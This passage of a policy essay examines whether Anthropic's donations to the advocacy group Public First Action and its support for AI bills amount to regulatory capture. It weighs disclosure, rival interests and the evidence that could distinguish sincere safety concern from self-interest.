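The movement's simplest reply is that its largest corporate donor gives openly. Anthropic announced both of its gifts and published terms that keep the money out of elections. That is a good answer to the charge that Public First Action is Anthropic's front group, but it doesn't cover the other donors, whom the group could also name if they agreed. The word "chiefly" is probably too strong as well, since Anthropic gave less than half of the money the group has announced. But Axios reported that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor in April 2026, so outsiders could hardly have known how much came from others.

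Supporters also point out that Anthropic backs rules that apply to itself. After Sacks's post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that SB 53 spares smaller companies and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a fairly good answer to the claim about startups, but a weaker one to the concern that the law favors Anthropic over its large rivals. Anthropic had published its own safety policy two years before SB 53 and may have found the law easier to follow than some competitors did.

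The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 was weaker than the leading proposal in Congress. A company that wanted to crush its rivals with regulation would not have written weaker rules, and neither would one that put safety above everything else. The draft looks more like ordinary self-interest from a company that wants some regulation, but on terms it can easily accept.

Defenders of the fellowships point out that many groups place experts in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has done so for decades, and Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for its AI fellows in the Senate. Horizon says it doesn't tell its fellows what positions to take. These points support requiring every office to disclose who pays its staff, but they don't show that either program is harmless, because a funder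 can shape policy by choosing people who already share its concerns.

A further reply is that accusations of capture can protect an industry from regulation. The industry's allies can argue that a rule costs too much if a large company opposes it and call it capture if the company supports it, which leaves no rule they would accept. Sacks was also a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI companies, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's arguments because of its interests should discount his for the same reason. His accusation may still be true, but it needs evidence about a particular rule, such as who would pay to comply and who would gain.

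Some warnings come from people with nothing to sell. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Obsolete argues that the reaction could not have been astroturfing, because no such campaign could draw more than 100 million views in a day. That argument is poor, since views show attention rather than agreement, and a paid campaign can exploit a post that is already spreading. Coxon's resignation is better evidence that he meant what he wrote.

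### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

It helps to check whether people held their views before they could profit from them. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on how AI systems can cause accidents, in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were also funding work on AI risk by then. This history makes it unlikely that Anthropic's leaders or the movement's donors invented the danger to sell products. It is much weaker evidence about why they favor particular rules today, because someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer regulation that suits their company.

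It would be more informative if a donor supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models gain new abilities, for example, would probably hurt the leading developer most. If Anthropic campaigned for that provision while it had the strongest models, the capture theory would be hard to defend. If it supported reporting rules but quietly opposed every limit on its own development, Sacks would look much closer to right.

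Internal memos could reveal more about why Anthropic supports a bill. If staff compared the bill's cost to Anthropic with its cost to OpenAI or to startups, and recommended supporting it for that reason, the memos would be strong evidence of capture. Memos showing that the company accepted a competitive loss for the sake of safety would be evidence against capture. Such documents rarely become public without a lawsuit.

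Until then, researchers could compare what advocacy groups with and without Anthropic funding asked for in the same bill, before and after the gifts. If the funded groups repeatedly pushed less hard for provisions that Anthropic disliked, that would suggest influence, though, as with company-funded research, it wouldn't prove it. A change soon after a gift, on a subject where the group had already taken a clear position, would be much stronger evidence.

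### What it means to depend on one developer

Anthropic can influence Public First Action without threatening it. The group's leaders know that a third gift is possible and that publicly attacking the company might make it less likely. They could be honest and still focus on OpenAI's failures instead of Anthropic's, or criticize a weak bill without naming the company that wrote it. Donors who own Anthropic shares have a similar conflict even when the company gives nothing, because a rule that slowed Anthropic could make them poorer.

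The October draft was a natural test of donor influence, because it would have overridden state laws that the movement had fought for. But even if Carson had supported the draft, it would have been hard to know whether he was protecting a donor or repeating his own opinion, because he had already accepted that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws.

Other parts of the movement criticize Anthropic more freely. Transformer, which published the most detailed attack on the draft, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include donors linked to effective altruism. PauseAI wants a halt that would stop Anthropic's main work, but it also quotes the company's own alarm about superhuman AI to support its case. Money from effective altruists clearly doesn't prevent criticism of Anthropic, though money from Anthropic itself might.

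A donor's influence over a group also depends on how easily the group could do without the money. Anthropic supports NPR financially, which NPR disclosed at the end of its article about AI money in the midterms, but NPR has many other sources of income. Public First Action may have them too, but outsiders can't check. The group could make its independence more credible by naming its other large donors, limiting the share of its budget from any one developer, and publishing its position on a bill before the developer announces its own.
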